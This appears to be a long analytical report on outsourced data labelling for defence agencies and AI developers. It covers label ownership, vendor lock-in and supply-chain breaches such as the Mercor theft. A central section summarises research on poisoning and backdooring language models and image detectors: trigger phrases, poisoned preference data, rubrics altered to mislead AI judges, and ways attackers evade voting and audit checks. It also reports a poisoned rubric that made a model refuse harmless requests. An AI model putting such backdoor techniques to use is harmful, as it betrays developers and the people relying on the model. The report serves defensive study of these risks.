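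A new top secret clearance takes more than a few days to get. Some of the recruits probably had clearances already, since the company employs many military veterans, and others may have started on unclassified images. The company's headcount therefore overstates how fast it could take over secret work.

Growth then slowed, and the company had 150 employees in Virginia by October 2026, when it celebrated expanding its headquarters to 30,000 square feet with more secure facilities, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). Seekr's agents may reduce the number of people the company needs. If an agent draws the first boxes and a person corrects them, each annotator can get through more images. NGA would then depend less on the number of annotators and more on Seekr's software. But people tend to accept plausible suggestions, so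 reviewers may miss errors they would not have made themselves.

The company says its accuracy is about 95%, but its method for measuring this does not appear in public accounts. The figure could mean that annotators find 95% of the objects, or that 95% of the boxes they draw are correct. These rates can differ widely, so the xView team set a separate pass mark for each.

Moving these annotators to another firm could be difficult even if their clearances transferred smoothly. Some chose Enabled Intelligence for its hours, coaching and working environment, and might leave a successor that didn't offer the same.

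### Who owns the labels?

An agency is locked in if switching suppliers means losing things it cannot easily rebuild. In labelling, these are the finished labels, the class list and guidelines, the software, and the records of who labelled what and how well.

For ordinary Pentagon contracts, *Subpart 227.71* of the defence purchasing regulations sets the government's rights in technical data, which depend mainly on who paid to create the data. If the government paid for everything, it generally gets unlimited rights and can give the data to anyone. If the government and the company both paid, the government can share the data only for government purposes for a set period, normally five years, and without restriction after that. If the company paid for everything, the government usually can't pass the data to a competitor.

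Labels that NGA orders and pays for should normally fall under the first rule. But the regulations usually let the Pentagon use technical data about commercial services only within the government, and require the company's written permission before the data is shown to another firm. GovCon Wire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service* describes Sequoia as "data labeling-as-a-service", but that description doesn't determine which rules apply. Lawyers could also argue over whether a label is data about the service or is itself what NGA bought. The contract probably resolves this, but its terms are not public.

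The government's right to data is of little use unless the company delivers the data. The regulations tell contracting officers to list each item the company must deliver, with its format, schedule and standard for acceptance. This list matters most for guidelines. The government has unlimited rights in changes to technical data that it supplied, which would probably cover a firm's improvements to NGA's class list. But many decisions, such as whether a helicopter without rotor blades counts as a helicopter, may exist only in messages between annotators and supervisors. Unless NGA orders a written log of those decisions, a new firm will have to make them again and may decide differently.

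Software has separate rules, and a company that wrote its labelling program with its own money normally keeps control of it. NGA can still switch if it can export the labels in a form that other programs can read. A box is easy to export because it is only four coordinates and a class. The links that identify the same truck across 500 frames of video, or the history of who corrected a label, are more likely to get lost. Kant says his company has an "open architecture approach", which would reduce this problem if it covers those links and histories.

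Quality records are the easiest to overlook. The government has unlimited rights in test data when testing was part of the work it ordered. But the regulations' definition of technical data, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data* (2023), excludes management information, and a company could argue that its individual annotators' error rates are management information.

Those records can save a new supplier a lot of work. For example, a set of a million labels might contain 50,000 errors, with 40,000 of them in 100,000 labels from two difficult classes. If the records show this, the new supplier can find 80% of the errors by checking only those 100,000 labels. Without the records, it would have to check about 800,000 labels at random to find as many.

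These rules don't automatically apply to the CDAO's agreement with Scale, because the parties to an other transaction agreement negotiate their own terms. The risk of lock-in is also greater under this agreement, because a unit that replaced one of Scale's products would have to make the replacement work with Scale's other products.

Scale is aware of the issue. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, written for the company in November 2026, Mohamed says that an agency can own or control seven of the eight parts of a tailored AI system "on the right terms", including the agency's structured knowledge of its field and the tests that score every change. He also lists the cost of switching later among the expenses buyers tend to overlook. The advice is sensible, but it does not show that the CDAO got such terms.

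NGA has one protection that does not depend on a supplier's contract. In 2024 it started a pilot to accredit AI models that analyse imagery, so that they all meet the same standards for accuracy and for telling objects apart, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. If NGA keeps its own test images, it can train the same model separately on each of two firms' labels and see which version works better.

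### Palantir as a comparison

Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Commanders use the software to combine information and plan operations. Officers may not notice if NGA changes labelling firms, but if the Pentagon replaced Palantir, it would have to reconnect many sources of data and retrain the system's daily users. For its 2027 budget, the Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to the system.

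On 4 August 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". He told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services by the end of March 2027 and to look for more money through 2028. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reported that he did not specify which products the money would buy. Over the eight months, the full amount comes to about $30 million a month, more than three times what Sequoia would average if its spending reached the ceiling.

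*Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the memo also did not explain why the Pentagon could skip a competition. US law allows no-bid contracts in certain cases, such as when only one company can do the work, but a contracting officer has to justify them in writing. The memo was an instruction to officials to find money, not a contract, so the justification could have come later. A Pentagon official called such memos "standard practice" for many companies but declined to name another company.

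Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal commitments since 2024, about half of it through contracts with no other bidder, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. In March 2026 the Army gave Palantir a one-year order worth up to $38.7 million for software licences and support staff, on the grounds that only one company could provide them. HigherGov lists that order and gives the same reason for a Navy order of Palantir licences.

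That reason is true in a narrow sense, since only Palantir can license its software. But the Army made the important choice earlier, when it built its work around that software. In 2025 it combined 75 contracts and subcontracts involving Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). Combining contracts can lower prices, but it also makes Palantir the easiest company to order from.

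Labels are easier to compare, because NGA could ask several firms to label the same images, check the results against its experts' labels and choose the best. Scale's agreement with the CDAO looks much more like Palantir's business than the other labelling deal does. Each unit that adopts Donovan gives the Pentagon another reason to renew with Scale, and the agreement lets the Pentagon renew without considering other firms.

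### Britain and other allies

Allied governments publish much less about labelling than the US does. They often buy labels as part of a larger AI project, so the labels have no separate price. Britain has the clearest public record, and its contracts are tiny compared with American ones.

Britain's Project SPOTTER uses AI to find military objects in satellite images, so that analysts know which images to examine first. The UK Ministry of Defence paid Helyx, a British company, £124,401 to provide annotators and data scientists for about nine weeks (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024). At that rate, a year would cost roughly £700,000, less than a twentieth of the bridge contract that NGA awarded Scale the same summer.

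The ministry had advertised work worth up to £1.26 million, but because of a budget restriction it could initially pay for only one quarter. Short funding periods make it easy to change suppliers but hard for a supplier to keep trained annotators. The ministry separately hired PA Consulting for £1.83 million to provide a machine-learning team, according to Stotles' *SPOTTER ML OPS (Data Scientist Team)*.

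In December 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence asked companies for advice on a much larger labelling service. It described its existing arrangements as slow, inconsistent and divided among separate teams of officials and contractors. Under a new contract, it would outsource labelling at scale for the first time. Annotators would need security clearances, and all people and data would have to be in the UK.

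The UK Ministry of Defence's *Early Market Engagement Event* (2025) invited suppliers to a meeting that February but did not commit the ministry to buying anything. There is still no public sign of a large award. If the ministry chooses an outside supplier, its rules will exclude most of the world's annotators, as NGA's do, and a second firm would have far fewer people with security clearances to recruit from in Britain than in the United States.

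## 2023 to 2026: Experiments on deliberately corrupted training data

Security clearances protect secrets and also reduce the risk that an annotator will sabotage the labels. Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training data so that a model learns something harmful. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much poisoned data this takes by running attacks themselves, mostly on models much smaller than the leading ones.

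Most of the experiments concern backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a pattern in an image, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

### Careless and coordinated errors

Suppose three annotators decide whether each of 10,000 images shows a missile launcher, and the firm keeps the majority's answer. Each annotator carelessly mislabels 10% of the images, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same image, which has a probability of

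3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore cuts the wrong labels from about 1,000 to about 280. The remaining errors are scattered and tend to have little effect on a model that learns from many examples.

Suppose that 50 of the images show a launcher and that some of the annotators have agreed to mark all 50 "no launcher". They label the other images as accurately as their colleagues do.

| Dishonest annotators out of three | Launchers the majority misses |
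|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| One | 19% |
| Two or three | 100% |

A single dishonest annotator succeeds whenever at least one of the other two makes a mistake, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. Two dishonest annotators always outvote the honest one. Yet the total number of wrong labels rises only from about 280 to about 330 in 10,000, so a buyer who estimated the error rate from a few hundred images would not notice the increase.

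Assigning annotators to images at random helps protect a buyer from dishonest annotators. If a tenth of a large workforce were dishonest, two or more of them would be assigned the same image only 2.8% of the time. Random assignment does not protect the buyer from a dishonest firm, because anyone who controls the firm's software can choose who votes or change the answer afterwards.

### Poisoned feedback and demonstrations

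In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an RLHF annotator who dishonestly marked harmful answers as better whenever a secret word appeared. They altered 212 pairs, or 0.5% of a public preference dataset. The reward model then favoured the safer answer in only 42.5% of test pairs containing the secret word, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall.

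Corrupting the finished chatbot was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data, or 3% if the attacker targeted only one topic. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical. They also assumed that the developer reused the same prompts in both stages of training and did not check the labels. *Best-of-Venom*, a 2024 paper, found that 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor in a reward model.

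*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on the web text that language models first learn from depended on the number of poisoned documents more than on their share of the data, which had looked decisive in the earlier experiments. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Training that model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect it from the attack.

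A second set of experiments is more relevant to labelling firms, which seldom supply web text but do write demonstrations. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on examples of refusing harmful requests, mixed with poisoned examples of complying with them after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

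The experiments did not test whether backdoors planted in web text would survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and an attacker who wanted a model to insert subtle errors into code might need far more examples.

How a developer should choose suppliers depends partly on whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. If the share matters more, a firm that provides 2% of the data can do little harm, and a developer with a dozen suppliers is fairly safe. If a few hundred examples are enough, any of the dozen could plant a backdoor, and each new supplier adds to the risk. The evidence that a fixed number is enough is strongest for web text and demonstrations. Preference data may behave differently, since Rando and Tramèr found that the share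 mattered more there.

A firm that supplies both demonstrations and preferences may be especially dangerous. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, corrupted the two kinds of data separately and together. In their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, clean preference training completely removed the effect of altering up to 4% of the demonstrations of how to refuse harmful requests. But when they altered 0.5% of those demonstrations, about 22 examples, along with 1% of the preference pairs, the model complied with harmful requests every time the trigger appeared.

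That result came from a method that trains the language model directly on preferences. When Sanderson and colleagues used a separate reward model, as in standard RLHF, corrupting 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. Adding corrupted demonstrations made the attack work on the larger models, but it still failed on the smallest. A developer that tested each dataset separately would therefore underestimate the danger. Buying demonstrations from one firm and preferences from another would make the combined attack harder.

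Other results are less alarming. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) altered 10% of the preference pairs, yet the attack worked only 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. The models had learned to rate the poisoned answer above the alternative but often did not write such answers themselves. Small differences in the attacker's goal and the training method evidently have a large effect on the success rate, so no single percentage should be treated as the amount of altered data needed to corrupt a commercial chatbot.

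Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen an existing one. The attacker would have to poison an earlier stage of training and run a server that the model could reach throughout its training, which the paper describes as hard to arrange in practice.

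### Rubrics and automatic scoring

One altered rubric can affect thousands of scores, whereas a dishonest annotator has to corrupt preference choices one at a time. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite the general instructions an AI judge follows to pick the better of two answers. They kept versions that preserved the judge's accuracy on a standard test but lowered it on other questions.

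In the worst case, the judge's accuracy on the standard test rose from 68.6% to 70.6%, but on a different set of questions about harmful content it fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, little better than guessing. In blind comparisons, people tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals, though each comparison involved only 30 judgements. An outside AI judge preferred the models trained with the altered rubrics only about 40% of the time. One altered rubric treated not engaging as the safest response, so the model trained with it refused harmless requests.

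Letting three AI judges vote recovered at most 3.7 percentage points of the lost accuracy. All three used the same bad rubric, so their errors were as correlated as those of two colluding annotators.

This experiment is relevant to labelling firms because writing rubrics is now a large part of their work, and because a buyer who read the altered rubrics might well have approved them. But Ding and colleagues could test their edits on samples of the questions they wanted to corrupt, and a supplier may not have such samples. Their rubrics were also general instructions, whereas experts often write a separate rubric for each question, so that a bad one damages only that question.

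Some reinforcement learning scores a model's output by fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no preference labels for an attacker to alter. But an attacker can still poison the tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) showed that about 200 poisoned samples could plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset. Developers that move from preference labels to reinforcement-learning environments therefore still have to trust whoever builds the tasks.

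### Labelled images

A labelling firm usually receives images from its customer and returns only the labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by corrupting only the labels in its training data. *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of object detection, treats label-only poisoning as the realistic threat to a buyer that outsources annotation and audits the results.

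In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the 2023 experiment on 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They altered 1,500 labels, or 3%. The resulting model misclassified 99.7% of the images in one class when they carried a faint wave pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points, which a buyer might notice if it had a clean model to compare with. When the trigger was a small patch in the corner instead, the attack worked only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the 2023 paper.

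An attacker may not need a trigger to make a model overlook one kind of vehicle. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) trained a model to recognise vehicles by their sound and relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which was 0.5% of the training data. The model then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying every truck would lower overall accuracy by at most three points. A rarer vehicle, such as a missile launcher, would be even easier to hide this way.

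But the attack was easier to detect than the figure of 0.5% makes it seem. If 3% of the recordings were trucks, the 48 false labels affected about a sixth of them. A buyer who checked 20 truck recordings at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one false label.

The most direct military evidence is more reassuring. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks for TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They added a coloured patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to "military truck". With 20% of the images altered, the attack worked at most 10% of the time. With 40% altered, it worked at most 52.2% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary images also fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop any competent tester would have noticed.

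A larger dataset or a better attack might give a different result. Liezenga and colleagues also changed the images, which a firm that returns only labels could not do. Their results are good evidence that a few bad labels cannot easily plant a backdoor in every military detector. They give a buyer less information about an attack like the one on truck sounds, which needs no patch.

### What a labelling firm could do

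A labelling firm knows the customer's guidelines and class list, and often how the customer checks the work. For chatbots, the firm may write both the question and the answer. But it does not control the training, usually can't see other suppliers' data, and may never learn whether an attack worked. The customer may test the data and discard some of it.

The attacker also has to get any trigger into the finished model's input. Typing a phrase is enough for a public chatbot, but for a drone's image detector, someone would have to put a pattern on real vehicles, and the detector would have to recognise it from different heights and in poor light.

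A firm that sabotaged its customers would risk its whole business, so the more likely culprits are an employee working for a foreign intelligence service or a hacker with access to the labelling software. One person could produce as much corrupted data as some of these experiments used. An annotator who writes ten demonstrations a day could produce 250 in five working weeks. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possibility but write that the practical feasibility of such an attack is less well studied.

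There appears to be no publicly documented case of a labelling firm deliberately corrupting a customer's data. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since a good backdoor stays hidden and a developer or agency that found one would have reasons not to disclose it. The experiments also do not show how likely a firm is to corrupt data deliberately.

### Checks and what they miss

Buyers often mix test items with known answers into the labelling work. These catch people who click at random, but not an annotator who answers honestly except when a particular vehicle appears. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) mentions that annotators can also work together to identify the test items. Test items offer buyers no protection against the labelling firm if the firm chooses them.

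Checking a random sample afterwards has a different weakness, which is that deliberate errors can be hard to tell from careless ones. Suppose a firm delivers 100,000 labels with 2,800 careless errors and 250 deliberate ones. A buyer who checks 500 labels has a 71% chance of finding at least one deliberate error, but will also find about 14 careless ones. Sorting the errors by class and annotator makes a pattern easier to see.

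Having several people label the same items can expose careless workers whom other controls miss. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, researchers hired crowd workers with approval ratings of at least 98%, but some still labelled posts without reading them. To find these workers, the researchers compared each worker's labels with those of the majority of seven others who labelled the same posts. They removed anyone who agreed with that majority less than a quarter of the time.

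An annotator who lies about one item in 200 would pass that test easily. Overlap also fails if colluding annotators form a majority or the firm changes the final answers. A buyer can reduce this risk by having a second firm or its own experts relabel some items, with extra checks on rare and important classes. NGA's single-award contract for Maven's labels makes it harder to use a second firm, so checks by NGA's own analysts matter more.

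Provenance records list who created each label, who changed it and when. A buyer can use them to detect labels that were altered after the annotator finished and, if it finds one false label, to trace the same person's other work. But the records don't stop a dishonest annotator from signing a false label, and they are less useful if only the firm keeps them and the firm is the suspect.

A test set that the buyer owns and keeps secret is probably the best check on targeted errors, as long as the buyer scores each class separately. If only 10 of 10,000 test images show launchers, a model can miss all 10 and still score 99.9%. The set needs enough launchers to make such a failure obvious. It won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* also recommends testing after reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened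 a weak backdoor.

Software can help find suspicious labels. Dey and Islam compared each label with the labels of similar-looking images. When they judged similarity with the model trained on the corrupted labels, an altered label looked more suspicious than an unaltered one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With an image model not trained on those labels, the figure was 97%. That model was trained on general images, so it might do worse on radar or satellite images.

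Removing the suspicious labels did not always remove the backdoor. In the three hardest of four tests, about a quarter of the attack remained after the audit that Dey and Islam favoured. For some pairs of classes, a rival audit ranked the altered labels better but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. Dey and Islam recommend retraining the model on the cleaned data and testing the retrained model, instead of relying on an audit's detection score.

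### The 2025 official guidance

In May 2025 the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, announced guidance on AI data security that it had written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The full text, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, sets out general practices for securing data and then covers the data supply chain, poisoned data and changes in data over time. Its detailed examples of supply-chain risks come from datasets collected from the web, but many of its recommendations apply equally to a labelling firm.

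The agencies advise organisations to sign datasets digitally, including those for RLHF, and to have anyone who revises the data sign the revision. They recommend a log that users can add to but not rewrite, so that no single organisation can alter data without leaving a trace. They also say buyers should "strongly consider" requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, though a firm with an undiscovered saboteur could sign that certificate in good faith.

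Later experiments make some of the agencies' advice look weaker. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned samples, but Souly and colleagues found that this did little even when clean samples vastly outnumbered poisoned ones. The agencies also suggest combining several models so that a poisoned model will not decide the result on its own. That works only if the models do not share the poisoned data or, as Ding and colleagues found, a bad rubric.

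The agencies also associate a gradual loss of accuracy with ordinary ageing of a model as conditions change, and a sudden, dramatic loss with poisoning. A backdoor causes no such loss until someone uses the trigger. Mislabelled examples of a rare vehicle may also change the overall score too little for an operator to notice, so an agency that follows this advice still needs to track accuracy for each important class.

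## March 2026: The theft of data from Mercor

In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of expert training data, and downloaded some of its files. Mercor was working for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a single theft could expose the plans of four competitors.

### How the hackers got in

The attack came through LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI models. A hacking group called TeamPCP had already tampered with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy on their code, and the altered version gave the hackers the passwords for publishing new releases.

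Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, blame three weaknesses in how it prepared its releases (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). Every step ran in the same environment, so the security scanner, Trivy, could read passwords meant only for publishing. Those passwords stayed valid for a long time. LiteLLM had also not fixed, or "pinned", the exact version of Trivy to use, so its systems automatically installed the altered one.

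At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the hackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software. They soon uploaded another. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM says that PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, but that may be an underestimate. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the block at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. It says researchers discovered the attack only at 11:48, when the malware accidentally crashed their system. LiteLLM itself warned anyone who had installed the library before 16:00 that day.

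Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) tells affected experts that the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. Blocking LiteLLM on PyPI did not help companies that had already installed it, because a stolen password works until someone cancels it. Mercor writes that it detected the activity quickly, but the intruder had six days to copy files.

### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

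On 30 March Lapsus$, a gang that steals data for ransom, offered Mercor's files for sale on Telegram, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach*. Mercor confirmed the next day that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reported that Mercor's spokesperson would not say whether Lapsus$ was involved or whether anyone had taken data.

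How Lapsus$ got the files is unclear. TeamPCP tampers with software, while Lapsus$ usually tricks people into revealing their passwords, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Researchers at the security company Wiz thought the two groups had recently started working together.

Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Copying that much is feasible, since an intruder could transfer four terabytes in six days at about 62 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary home connection. But the article presents the total as Mercor's finding, when it came from hackers who were trying to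 sell the files and had good reason to exaggerate.

On 25 June Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation was complete. The table sets its findings beside other people's claims.

| | Mercor confirmed | Others claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Data taken | Intruder downloaded files, amount not given | Four terabytes (Lapsus$) |
| People affected | "Very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 (a lawsuit) |
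| Customers' secrets | "Very limited" impact | Possible loss of training methods (press reports) |

The two counts of people affected, 40,000 and five million, may both be right, because the first is only 0.8% of the second. The higher figure comes from a complaint that Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed on 1 April, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. She filed it one day after Mercor confirmed the breach and almost three months before the company finished its review, so the number was probably an estimate.

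By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Some make claims that go well beyond the theft, including one that accuses Mercor of breaking federal rules by sharing applicants' background checks with its partners. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative. The lawsuits are evidence of what contractors believe Mercor kept about them, but they do not establish that hackers took it.

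Later investigations have revealed more about TeamPCP's campaign than about Mercor. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK, which reconstructed who was exposed but did not confirm that each organisation had lost data. In July an FBI advisory warned that some of the campaign's victims later faced extortion, according to Vicens (2026), in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*. In August Australian police charged two men whom they accuse of being leading members of TeamPCP, but the charges do not establish who took Mercor's files.

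### Meta stopped and OpenAI carried on

Within days of Mercor's confirmation, Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely. Meta made no public comment at first. WIRED broke the news, and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) and others relayed it. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. Anthropic did not comment publicly.

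In its June update, Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the past few months. This is hard to reconcile with teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which reports that Meta had ended its work with Mercor after a security review. Mercor may have been counting only the developers that were still its customers. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Its headline said Mercor had lost Meta because of the breach, so Meta had apparently not returned by then.

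Meta was unusually free to leave Mercor because its stake in Scale had given it priority access to another large supplier. OpenAI's reasons for continuing to work with Mercor are less clear. It may have learned that its own data was safe, or it may have needed Mercor's experts too much to stop.

Google apparently stayed with Mercor after the theft, although the year before it had planned to leave Scale over the risk that Meta would learn its secrets. One likely reason is that a supplier can repair its security after a breach, whereas a competitor's stake is permanent. Google may also have had fewer alternatives for expert work than for the simpler labelling it bought from Scale. Mercor's revenue kept growing after the breach, which hurt the company less than the Meta deal hurt Scale.

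### What stolen labelling data reveals

A thief could get a developer's rubrics as well as its instructions to annotators. Rubrics express the developer's preferences as numbers. For example, a medical rubric might deduct ten points for missing a dangerous drug interaction and one point for excessive length. Anyone who reads it learns how the developer weighs safety against brevity, and can use the same rubric to train another model.

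The rubrics are also expensive. If each takes ten hours to write at $80 an hour, a set of 50,000 costs $40 million in pay alone. A thief can copy the set for almost nothing and sell it more than once. An American competitor that bought it would risk a ruinous lawsuit, but a developer beyond the reach of US courts might worry less.

Task sets include the "stumpers" that show where a model is weak, and some sets are secret tests. If a test leaks, the developer has to pay for a new one, because competitors may have trained on the questions.

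A firm that serves several developers is a better target for thieves than any one customer's project team. If its files show three developers ordering tax-law tasks in the same month, a thief can infer where the industry is heading. A developer can limit the damage from any one breach by dividing its work among suppliers, but each new supplier is another place to break into. If each of a dozen suppliers independently has a 3% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%.

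Mercor's main reassurance is that many customers run their projects on their own platforms. This should keep most task sets out of Mercor's systems. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the breach allegedly exposed screenshots of workers' computers. A screenshot taken while an expert worked on OpenAI's platform, for example, could show the task and the instructions. Mercor has not confirmed that the hackers took any screenshots.

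The personal files are valuable for different reasons. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by one of the law firms suing Mercor, says the company held recorded interviews and facial biometric data. People cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. A foreign intelligence service could also use a list of experts and their projects to choose whom to bribe or impersonate.

Stolen credentials sometimes let an intruder change files as well as read them, which could allow the kind of tampering that researchers have tested in poisoning experiments. Mercor did not say in either of its June statements whether the intruder altered anything. Customers that kept their own copies of delivered data could compare them with Mercor's.

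### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, less than two weeks after the Meta deal, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had left project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, covering work for Google, Meta and xAI.

At least seven of the documents were instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. They described faults Google saw in Bard, its chatbot at the time, such as trouble with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for fixing them. An xAI project had a list of 700 prompts for improving a model's conversation, on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse. A competitor with these labelling files could have learned what weaknesses Google saw in Bard without seeing any of the model's code.

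Other files listed contractors' names and private email addresses, and one spreadsheet sorted workers into good performers and suspected cheats. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, so an outsider might have changed annotators' instructions. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems.

An intruder certainly downloaded data from Mercor, but most of its contents are unconfirmed. In Scale's case, reporters saw the data, but there is no evidence that a competitor or criminal used it. Scale probably made its mistake for convenience. A firm that adds and removes thousands of temporary workers can avoid managing an account for each one by sending everyone the same link. But the link still works after a worker leaves, and the firm cannot tell who has passed it on.

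### Shared software

Mercor could have protected itself from the malicious versions by pinning LiteLLM to a fixed version or by waiting before it installed updates. Systems that fetch the newest version once an hour have a two-in-three chance of downloading one that is online for 40 minutes. Waiting a week would have avoided the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official packaged server used pinned versions, and customers who ran it were not affected. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to let those through.

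LiteLLM was compromised again in October 2026. In May its developers had accidentally published a file containing a key to one of their internal tools. They removed the file but never cancelled the key, and an attacker used it to release another malicious version, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. That version stayed online for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen passwords. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach when Martin wrote.

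Mercor says it has audited all its outside software since March, replaces its keys regularly and pays independent researchers to look for weaknesses. Those are sensible measures, and cancelling old keys would have prevented the October attack on LiteLLM. But a developer with a dozen suppliers has to rely on each of them to do the same, and two suppliers that use the same library can both be breached through it on the same day.

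### Remote experts and false identities

Most experts work from home on their own computers, so a labelling firm has to verify people it never meets in person. Someone can pass an interview and then sell their account to a less qualified person. A more dangerous impostor might want to read a developer's instructions or corrupt its data.

This has worked in other industries. The US Justice Department announced in June 2025 that North Korean workers had used stolen or false identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. In one case, someone overseas gained access to data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Labelling projects are probably easier to enter than permanent jobs, because they recruit quickly and last only weeks or months.

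Lapsus$ claimed to have passport photographs, face scans and 20-minute recorded interviews, which are almost everything such an impostor would need to imitate an expert on a video call using AI software. Mercor said in June that it had no evidence that the stolen data had been used for fraud. Such fraud can happen much later, however, and the free credit monitoring Mercor offered would not detect a false account at another labelling firm.

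Firms can make impersonation harder by repeating identity checks during a project and looking for sudden changes in a worker's location or writing. But stricter monitoring produces more recordings and screenshots that could be stolen. A firm that deletes the recording after checking a worker's face gets most of the benefit with much less risk.

### Security certificates

Buyers often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's security controls. The fuller version tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Companies have a lot of freedom to choose which controls to include, so two suppliers with clean reports can have very different protection.

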